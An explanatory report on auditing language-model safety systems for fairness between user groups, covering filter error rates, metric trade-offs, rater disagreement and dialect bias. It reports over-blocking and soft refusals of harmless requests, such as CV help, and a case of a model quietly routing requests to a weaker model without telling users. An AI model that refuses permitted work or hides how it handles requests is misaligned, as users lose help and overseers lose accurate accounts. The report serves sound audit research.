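# Auditing the safety systems of language models for fairness between groups of users

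## What safety systems do and whom their mistakes affect

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that can answer questions, write and hold a conversation. Companies that offer these models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, also use a safety system, which is everything they add to stop harmful use. This includes training the model to refuse some requests, filters (separate programs that scan prompts and answers and block or flag some of them), account monitoring and age checks.

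All of these parts mistakenly stop some harmless messages and let some harmful ones through, and these mistakes may affect some groups more than others. A filter might block harmless messages more often when the writer uses a minority dialect or mentions gay people. A fairness audit tries to measure these differences. What it has to measure depends on where in the system a decision is made and what record the decision leaves.

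### The path of one message

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to improve her CV, which includes her name, address, phone number and a line about volunteering at a mosque.

She first needs an account, and the provider decides whether to give her one and on what terms. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. Age checks, which sort users into adults and minors, also happen at this stage. The record at this stage is the account and its settings, which someone other than the user can sometimes change. Under the parental controls in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a parent can link accounts with a teenager and change the settings. The parent can't read the conversations, but may be notified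 if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

Her message then reaches the prompt filter. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, runs every prompt through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, Microsoft tells the developer who built the chatbot how severe it rated the text and whether the filter blocked it. The woman sees these results only if the developer shows them to her. Microsoft doesn't store prompts for filtering purposes, so the developer's copy may be the only lasting record of this step.

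Safety systems can do more than block a request or let it through. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, and when one detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer, which a user would have trouble noticing. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a starker case, in which Claude Fable 5 sent some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic said that it would make the switch visible and that its API, the interface through which other programs call the model, would return a reason for each refusal. Outside auditors can't count these interventions until a company makes them visible.

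If the prompt passes, the response depends on the model's training. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training with a written constitution and human feedback. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions that could enable violence but to answer historical or educational questions about it, leaving out operational detail where necessary. A trained refusal comes with no score or label, so a person or program has to read the text to tell it from an answer. This gets hard when the model produces a soft refusal, which avoids the task without openly declining it. For example, the woman might get general tips about CVs instead of a CV.

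A filter also checks the model's answer and can withhold it from the user. On Azure, the developer receives the same category-by-category record for the answer as for the prompt.

The last decision concerns her account. Monitoring systems search for patterns across many conversations, and at OpenAI trained staff read what the automated tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation. They may dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation, or ban the user. If the company sees an imminent and credible danger to others after the deeper investigation, it calls the police.

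These flags create the longest-lasting records. Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with which Anthropic groups Claude conversations by topic; in safety work, a small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. Microsoft also restricts human review to authorised employees, who need a team manager's approval for access. Governments can request records as well. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. Users can see less of this process than anyone else. Under OpenAI's moderation policy, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the company "may" notify users of an enforcement action and the reasons for it. They can appeal, but only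 if they know about the action.

### False positives and false negatives

Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these documents are full of personal details that also appear when someone is tracking or targeting another person. The classifiers also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their creatures' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

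Flagging the CV is a false positive, or over-blocking, which means the system blocks, flags or refuses something harmless. Missing the explicit translation is a false negative, or under-blocking, which means the system lets through something the provider's rules forbid. Here are invented counts for a filter that has handled 10,000 messages.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
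| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Although the false positive rate is low, about 71% of the blocked messages (198 of 278) are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones.

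A disparity is the difference between two groups in a rate like these. If the filter blocks 2% of one group's harmless messages and 5% of another's, the disparity is three percentage points. Other ways of comparing rates can lead to different conclusions.

Stacking several filters lets fewer harmful messages through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages and miss 20% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would miss a harmful message only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but nearly 3% of harmless messages would be blocked, because each has to pass all three filters. Real filters probably make mistakes on many of the same messages, which would reduce both effects. Still, a provider that adds filters to catch more misuse should expect to block more harmless messages, and if one filter blocks a group's messages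 slightly too often, the next may as well.

Companies publish some enforcement figures, but nobody can calculate these rates from them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. That isn't a false positive rate, because it omits wrongly banned users who never appealed and because the denominator should be the number of harmless accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes counts by type of violation, detection method and restriction. Readers can't tell from those categories which groups of people the mistakes affect.

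### Writers, subjects and the people a filter protects

These mistakes can harm a group when its members write the messages. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean no more than "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. People who write this way are a user group, and over-blocking keeps them from using the service.

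Safety systems may also make mistakes on messages about a group, whoever writes them. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Gay people are the subject group, but the writer could be anyone, such as a straight teacher preparing a lesson. A filter with this flaw makes it harder for everyone to talk about gay people.

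Under-blocking also harms the people a filter is meant to protect, who may never have used the system themselves. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. All five too often allowed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Such speech is hostile but contains no slur and may not name its target.

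A person can have more than one of these roles in the same message. Somebody who types "I am a gay man" is both writer and subject. An audit therefore has to state which role it is measuring, since a filter could work well for gay users on ordinary topics and still fail on messages about gay people.

### How the concern arose

Much of this research started from the sentence "I am a gay man." In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw describe a classifier for toxic comments that they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave that harmless sentence an unreasonably high toxicity score. People so often used "gay" as an insult that the word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall. The classifier therefore learned to treat the word itself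 as a sign of toxicity.

Two years later Sap and colleagues showed that the problem doesn't depend on identity words. They trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid workers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English, against 9.0% of those in what they call White-aligned English. Among tweets that workers had labelled offensive or hateful, it passed as clean 7.9% of those in White-aligned English and 1.1% of those in African American English.

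The people who labelled the tweets were part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of workers which dialect a tweet was in, the workers' average rating of whether it could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Three quarters of these workers were White, so a different group might have reacted differently. But if the original labels were biased against the dialect, the 46.3% figure is probably too low, because every harmless tweet that both the original workers and the classifier called offensive was counted as correct.

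The concern carried over to language models partly because they use some of the same moderation tools. Hartmann and colleagues tested five moderation services, including OpenAI's, which they say filters hate speech for ChatGPT. OpenAI's service did slightly better than most, but they found that the services in general still relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

Training a model to be cautious can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models tuned for safety with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, label too much text as abusive, while models trained only to follow instructions label too little. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models are much better at using context, so a current chatbot may not share the exact faults of a 2017 classifier, though nobody should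 assume that it doesn't. False alarms can also do more harm now. On a discussion page, someone might lose a comment, whereas a chatbot user can lose the help they came for and perhaps their account.

### What an audit is

Hartmann and colleagues describe audits as systematic evaluations of what a model does and where its behaviour causes problems. An audit for fairness between groups has six steps, and the Jigsaw study, although it concerned a simple classifier, went through all of them:

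1. Define a mistake. For Dixon and colleagues an over-blocking mistake was a non-toxic comment whose score came out above a chosen cut-off.
2. Probe the system. They built 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, by slotting identity words into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else".
3. Establish groups. They sorted the sentences by identity word. These were subject groups; the method needs no information about who wrote anything.
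4. Compute. They worked out the false positive and false negative rates for each word and compared them with the overall rates.
5. Report. They published the results, along with the code.
6. Correct. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected words harmlessly, and retrained the classifier. The gaps in false positive rates, summed over all the words, shrank by a bit more than a quarter, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't shrink them at all.

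Dixon and colleagues had an easier task than most auditors of chatbots will have. They owned the classifier, they could retrain it, and the groups they cared about were named in the test sentences. An outsider testing a chatbot sees only its inputs and outputs, and if the audit compares groups of users, a message often doesn't reliably show which group its sender belongs to. Errors in early steps also affect later ones. If the people who define a mistake in step 1 misread a dialect, as the workers who labelled those tweets seem to have done, the rates in step 4 will be wrong however carefully anyone computes them.

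## Defining a mistake and comparing groups

Two auditors can agree on which messages a filter blocked and still disagree about whether the filter is fair, because they compare different rates. Five comparisons cover most complaints. For the first four rows of the table, the auditor calculates the fraction for each group and checks whether the fractions match. The fifth comparison, the flip rate, should be close to zero.

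| Comparison | Formula | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | blocked messages ÷ all messages | "The filter blocks us more often than other people." |
| False positive rate | harmless messages blocked ÷ all harmless messages | "It blocks more of our harmless messages." |
| False negative rate | harmful messages let through ÷ all harmful messages | "It lets through more of the abuse aimed at us." |
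| Precision of blocks | harmful messages blocked ÷ all blocked messages | "When it blocks one of us, it's more likely to be wrong." |
| Flip rate | matched pairs with different outcomes ÷ all matched pairs | "It would have helped me if I had a different name." |

Block rates are the easiest to compare, since the auditor only needs the filter's decisions. Researchers call equal block rates demographic parity. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, flag toxic comments in a collection called Civil Comments. It flagged comments about Muslims 22.8 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. This gap doesn't show how often the model was wrong, because a larger share of the comments about Muslims may have been toxic. To measure errors, someone has to label each comment as toxic or not.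 The auditor can then compare false positive and false negative rates, and if both are equal across groups, the filter satisfies equalised odds.

Flip rates need no labels either, because the right response to a request should normally be the same for Emily and for Fatima. There are exceptions, such as questions about alcohol, where the user's age matters. But the flip rate alone doesn't show whose requests are blocked more often. Suppose a filter blocks only Fatima's version in 30 of 1,000 pairs and only Emily's in another 30. The flip rate is 6%, so the filter is erratic, but it blocks both women equally often. If the numbers are 55 and 5, the flip rate is still 6%, but the filter blocks Fatima five percentage points more often. Auditors should therefore report flips in each direction separately.

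Many filters produce a score, so whether a pair flips depends on the cut-off. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that estimates how likely a sentence is to be hateful. When only the group was changed, the sentence scored 0.88 for Black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for White people. A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would let through only the version about White people, but a cut-off of 0.6 would block all three, and the auditor would find no flips. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the scores vary.

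To fix this, they used a second prompt that tells the model to ignore which group the sentence names and to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. The scores became 0.72, 0.73 and 0.71. But a filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would now let all three versions through, so Black people and immigrants would lose protection without White people gaining any.

### Why no filter passes every test

Suppose groups A and B each send 10,000 messages, but B sends more harmful ones. A filter blocks 2% of each group's harmless messages and 90% of its harmful ones.

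| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless messages | 9,900 | 9,700 |
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 | 270 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 198 | 194 |
| Block rate | 2.88% | 4.64% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless share of blocked messages | 69% | 42% |

Both groups have grounds for complaint, even though the filter makes no distinction between them. It blocks B's messages more often, but when it blocks a message from A, the block is more likely to be a mistake.

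Closing one gap between the groups opens another. Suppose the provider raises the cut-off for B until the filter blocks only 288 of B's messages, the same number as for A. It might then block 97 harmless messages and 191 harmful ones. B's false positive rate would fall to 1%, half of A's, but 109 of B's harmful messages would get through instead of 30. The provider could instead equalize precision by blocking 594 of B's harmless messages rather than 194, but that would help nobody. It could also do so by cutting A's false positive rate to about 0.65% without missing more harmful messages, if it had a way to do that.

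A little algebra shows that no cleverer adjustment will work. Call the harmful share of a group's messages *p*, the false positive rate *f*, and the share of harmful messages that the filter catches *t*. Then:

- block rate = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)
- harmless blocked messages for every harmful one = (*f* ÷ *t*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If *f* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the block rates can match only if *t* equals *f*. Such a filter is useless because it blocks harmless messages at the same rate as harmful ones. Precision can match only if *f* is zero, assuming the filter catches any harmful messages. Even a filter that makes no mistakes would block 1% of A's messages and 3% of B's.

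So an auditor has to choose a measure, and the choice should depend on the complaint. The false positive rate matters most to people who lose a service they were using harmlessly, while the false negative rate matters most to the people a filter is supposed to protect. Precision matters when a provider bans accounts, because if staff relied on the flags in this example, most of their actions against group A would be mistakes. Block rates are useful as a first warning when nobody has labelled the messages yet. The example doesn't imply that group B's members are worse people, since a handful of persistent abusers could have sent most of those 300 messages.

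Differences in what groups write about can also distort a comparison. Suppose all the messages are harmless, and the filter blocks 1% of A's homework questions and 10% of A's medical questions, against 0.5% and 8% of B's. The filter is more lenient with B on both topics. But if 90% of A's questions are about homework and 90% of B's are medical, it blocks 1.9% of A's messages and 7.25% of B's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Biswas and colleagues warn about it when several auditors combine their results. Neither measure is the only true one here, since the rates by topic show where the filter goes wrong and the totals show how often it wrongly blocks each group.

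### Who decides what is harmful

False positive rates, false negative rates and precision all depend on labels. The provider's rules define what is harmful, but the provider's own experts, paid raters or another model must apply them to each message.

To see how much raters differ, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it incited hatred, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". In 30% of conversations, in-house safety experts chose "unsafe" and the majority of raters chose "safe"; in 4% the reverse happened. An auditor who used the experts' labels would therefore find a filter far too lax even if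 it matched the raters' majority view perfectly.

Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. About 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with about 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). These numbers are small, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration.

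Average differences are much smaller. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. When they compared Black with White raters, the Black rater had a 57% probability of giving the higher harm score, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image, the first two figures fell to 53% and 52%.

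But small average differences can hide large disagreements about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. The images came from a contest to produce unsafe pictures, and the researchers favoured those that trained raters had disagreed about, so people would probably disagree less about everyday content.

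*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with text. In the study, 100 people in the US each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The content of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly criminal, which left less of the variation for traits to explain. Race, income and sexual orientation didn't predict scores on their own, but race did affect how heavily people weighed some harms, including harm to children. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher scores.

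So the disagreements that matter for fairness probably occur mostly in a small share of messages, often ones about the groups themselves.

Not every disagreement is about values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a set of readable rules to each rater's labels for the 350 DICES conversations. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. Others disagreed about something the instructions left open, such as whether a chatbot may simply change the subject when a user makes an offensive remark. Clearer instructions would help with both problems but wouldn't resolve disagreements about values.

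Language models are a cheaper and more consistent source of labels than human raters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, reports that models agreed with each other more than human raters did. This agreement doesn't make them neutral, since they may share the same biases. Oesterling and colleagues also found that any two of the five models they tested gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of answers about drugs and weapons.

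It's also unclear whose judgement a model reproduces. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate prompts drawn from DICES and counted the ratings' low demographic sensitivity as a strength. But people's ratings sometimes differ by group, so a model whose ratings hardly differ may just be repeating one group's view. Telling a model which group to imitate helps only a little. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Google model, the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak.

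Knowing some of a person's own ratings seems to help more. Li and colleagues gave 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-5 and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with 26 when they gave it average ratings and asked it to predict individuals' ratings.

### How a majority vote can hide a disparity

Labelling projects usually settle disagreements by majority vote, so the label depends on who is on the panel. In the lynching conversation, a majority of 61 out of 104 raters said unsafe, but Aroyo and colleagues had deliberately recruited similar numbers of Black and White raters. If 80 White and 20 Black raters had voted at the same rates as their respective groups, only about 43 of the 100 would have said unsafe, and the label would have been "safe".

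Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the dataset labeled some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labeled safe. A filter trained on the majority's labels would learn to let those conversations through.

This can hide a disparity. Suppose people post 1,000 hostile messages about group A and 1,000 about group B. Everyone recognises the hostility towards A, but 300 of the messages about B use coded insults that mainly members of B understand, and a mixed panel votes them harmless. The filter catches 90% of the messages that the panel calls harmful and none of the coded ones.

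| | About group A | About group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to the panel | 1,000 | 700 |
| Of these, let through | 100 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Harmful according to the group's members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, let through | 100 (10%) | 370 (37%) |

An auditor who uses the panel's labels will report that the filter protects both groups equally. The 300 coded insults even improve the filter's record, because they count as harmless messages that it correctly let through.

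Majority labels can hide over-blocking in the same way, as probably happened when raters mistook harmless tweets in African American English for offensive ones. Auditors can guard against this by having members of each affected group label a sample, then publishing the rates under both sets of labels. Members of a group don't all agree (30% of the Black raters didn't call the lynching conversation unsafe), but readers should still know if the verdict changes with the labels.

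### Counting refusals

Trained refusals come without a label, so the auditor has to find them in the text of the answers. The easiest way is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A search gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly. It also picks up answers that contain such a phrase for another reason, such as a resignation letter, written at the user's request, that says "I'm sorry, but I can't continue".

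Alternatively, a second model can read each request with its answer and classify the answer as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. This method handles unusual wording better, but the judging model also makes mistakes, possibly more with some dialects or names. The auditor should remove signs of the user's identity where possible before the model judges the answers, and check a sample from each group by hand.

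Human readers are slow and don't always agree. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science read 600 answers and had to discuss the ambiguous ones. In some answers the model said it couldn't help but then supplied harmful content, and a phrase search would count those as refusals.

Soft refusals cause the opposite error, and they can change the result of an audit. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests from each of two groups. It openly refuses 40 from each group and gives vague, useless answers to another 10 from group A and 60 from group B. A phrase search finds a refusal rate of 4% for both groups. A careful reader finds 5% for A and 10% for B. A judging model that spots only half of the soft refusals would find 4.5% and 7%, halving the measured disparity.

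Some answers fail without being refusals of any kind. When Li and colleagues asked models to predict people's harm ratings, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time. Qwen3 8B never refused, but it completed only 65.6% of the tasks. Which model looks less helpful depends on whether an auditor counts refusals (Claude) or unfinished tasks (Qwen). For a fairness audit, it's best to record open refusals, soft refusals and other failures separately, because they all leave the user without help but each needs a different remedy from the provider.

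### When the rule itself is unequal

So far a mistake has meant a departure from the provider's rules. But a provider can apply a rule without error and still protect some people less than others.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests in which the Guardian asked chatbots to edit AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, replying that it couldn't alter real people's appearance without their permission. When the testers asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab. Claude replied that it couldn't edit images and wouldn't remove a hijab even if it could.

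The Guardian ran the tests after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that someone had altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which software produced the altered picture.

ChatGPT explained that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering, but it then added that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or her religious practice. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its maker's rules, but the results fit a rule against nudity. Under such a rule, removing the hijab is harmless and removing the dress is harmful, so the auditor would find no false positives or false negatives for ChatGPT and Grok in these tests. Matched prompts wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the tools might remove the hijab whatever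 the user's name or religion.

The disparity appears only if the auditor counts mistakes against the rule's purpose. If the rule exists to stop people from undressing a woman in a picture against her will, it covers what most women would mind but leaves out the removal of a hijab, which many Muslim women would mind very much. The false negative rate is then higher for women who wear a hijab.

An outright ban on the edit would block a woman who wants to see herself without her hijab, or a film-maker who needs to change a character's costume. The portraits showed nobody real, so the tests don't show what ChatGPT and Grok would do with a photograph of an identifiable woman, where the case for refusing is much stronger. A rule based on consent would treat the hijab and the dress alike, but would be harder to enforce because a chatbot usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed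 to the edit.

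## Testing filters with labelled text

The simplest audit of a filter uses texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, so it needs no users. The auditor sends each text to the filter, records the score and counts any score above a chosen cut-off as a block. The auditor then compares the blocks with the labels to calculate the error rates for each dialect, or for each group that the texts mention.

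### How the cut-off changes a disparity

Many commercial filters return a score between 0 and 1 and let customers choose the score at which to start blocking text. That choice can change the size of a disparity and even which group it hurts. Here are invented results for a filter that scores texts about group B a little higher than similar texts about group A.

| Cut-off | Harmless texts blocked, A | Harmless texts blocked, B | Harmful texts let through, A | Harmful texts let through, B |
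|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1% | 70% | 55% |

If the provider raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap in false positive rates shrinks from eight percentage points to half a point. But the filter then misses most harmful texts, and the gap in false negative rates grows from six points to 15, to group A's disadvantage. The ratio between two groups' rates can also grow while the difference shrinks. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 halves the gap in false positive rates, but group B's rate goes from just over twice A's to three times A's. An auditor should therefore test the cut-off that customers really use, or several cut-offs if nobody will disclose which one that is.

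Another option is AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the filter scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. But AUC can miss a serious disparity if it is calculated separately for each group. If a filter added 0.3 to every score for texts about Muslims, the AUC for those texts wouldn't change, because their order would stay the same. Dixon and colleagues' "pinned" AUC deals with this by mixing each group's texts half and half with texts from the whole dataset.

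### Five commercial services

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Perspective, using four public datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, both with mostly explicit hostility. SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults, and ToxiGen includes machine-written statements that are hateful without using slurs. Each cell in the table below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

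| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

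OpenAI's false negative rate of 33.2% is probably a misprint. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test would require a rate of about 54%.

Perspective let through three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC there was 83%, which means it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower cut-off would therefore have caught many more. Google's service flagged too many harmless texts, and a different cut-off wouldn't have helped, because its AUC on HateXplain was 52%, barely better than guessing.

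The mistakes also varied with the group a text was about. The services tended to over-block texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Hateful texts about disabled people often got through, as did those about Asian and Latinx people, especially with Microsoft's service. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of hatred towards these groups.

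Rankings of groups didn't carry over well from one dataset to another. OpenAI's pinned AUC for texts about LGBTQIA+ people was the lowest of any group on Civil Comments, at 72%, but the highest on HateXplain, at 95%. An auditor who used only one of these datasets could have concluded that the filter performed worst or best on texts about this group, depending on which dataset they chose.

One group's texts may be harder to judge than another's. To get around this, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity word in a sentence, turning "Being gay is great" into "Being straight is great", and compared the scores. They used 34 pairs of words, which gave 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at every service, while words for Latinx people mostly lowered them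 slightly compared with "white". Amazon's service, among the most accurate overall, had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish identity words in harmless sentences. OpenAI's had the least bias. The test gave no usable result for disabled people, because the templates didn't mention them and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

To find the causes of individual mistakes, the researchers then estimated how much each word contributed to a score by hiding words and scoring the text again. They also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of the sampled false positives from Microsoft's service but only 6% of Perspective's. Descriptions of hateful events that didn't endorse them were also a common cause, at 35% for Google. Between 6% and 9% of the false positives were counter-speech, where someone criticises hatred and often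 quotes it. Among the false negatives, reassuring words such as "lucky" and "health" had sometimes lowered the scores of hateful sentences.

### What has happened to these services

Two of the five services are closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before Hartmann and colleagues began testing it. It will retire the service on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement rates severity at several levels and handles many languages, whereas the old classifiers gave yes-or-no labels and supported only English.

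The other three still exist in some form. AWS's *DetectToxicContent* documents the toxicity detector in Amazon Comprehend. In April 2026, Amazon stopped offering new customers a related feature for checking prompts, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* directs them to Bedrock Guardrails instead. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, still describes Google's text moderation. OpenAI's service now accepts images as well as text, so it probably no longer uses the 2023 model that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

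The 2024 error rates therefore describe old versions. A service can also change without changing its name. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone comparing two groups should test both at the same time and keep the raw scores. Before the shutdown, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still study its mistakes but can't test new sentences.

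Newer technology doesn't make the old faults disappear. The uneven scores in the example from Ren and colleagues came from a language model.

### Dialects of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested how dialect affects filters that screen requests to image generators, whereas the five-service audit mostly concerned whom a text is about. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts, each with a standard version for comparison.

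They tested two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell again gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
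| Singaporean | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

NSFW-T blocked nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in Standard American English. One prompt for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English. OpenAI's service blocked almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed slightly more harmful ones in most dialects than in Standard American English.

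Kim and colleagues also fault LatentGuard for flagging more of the harmful prompts in dialect. The filter is meant to block such prompts, so the complaint here is that it misses more of them when they are written in Standard American English. LatentGuard's false positive rate also doubled for African American English, which raises the more usual complaint that the filter blocks harmless prompts.

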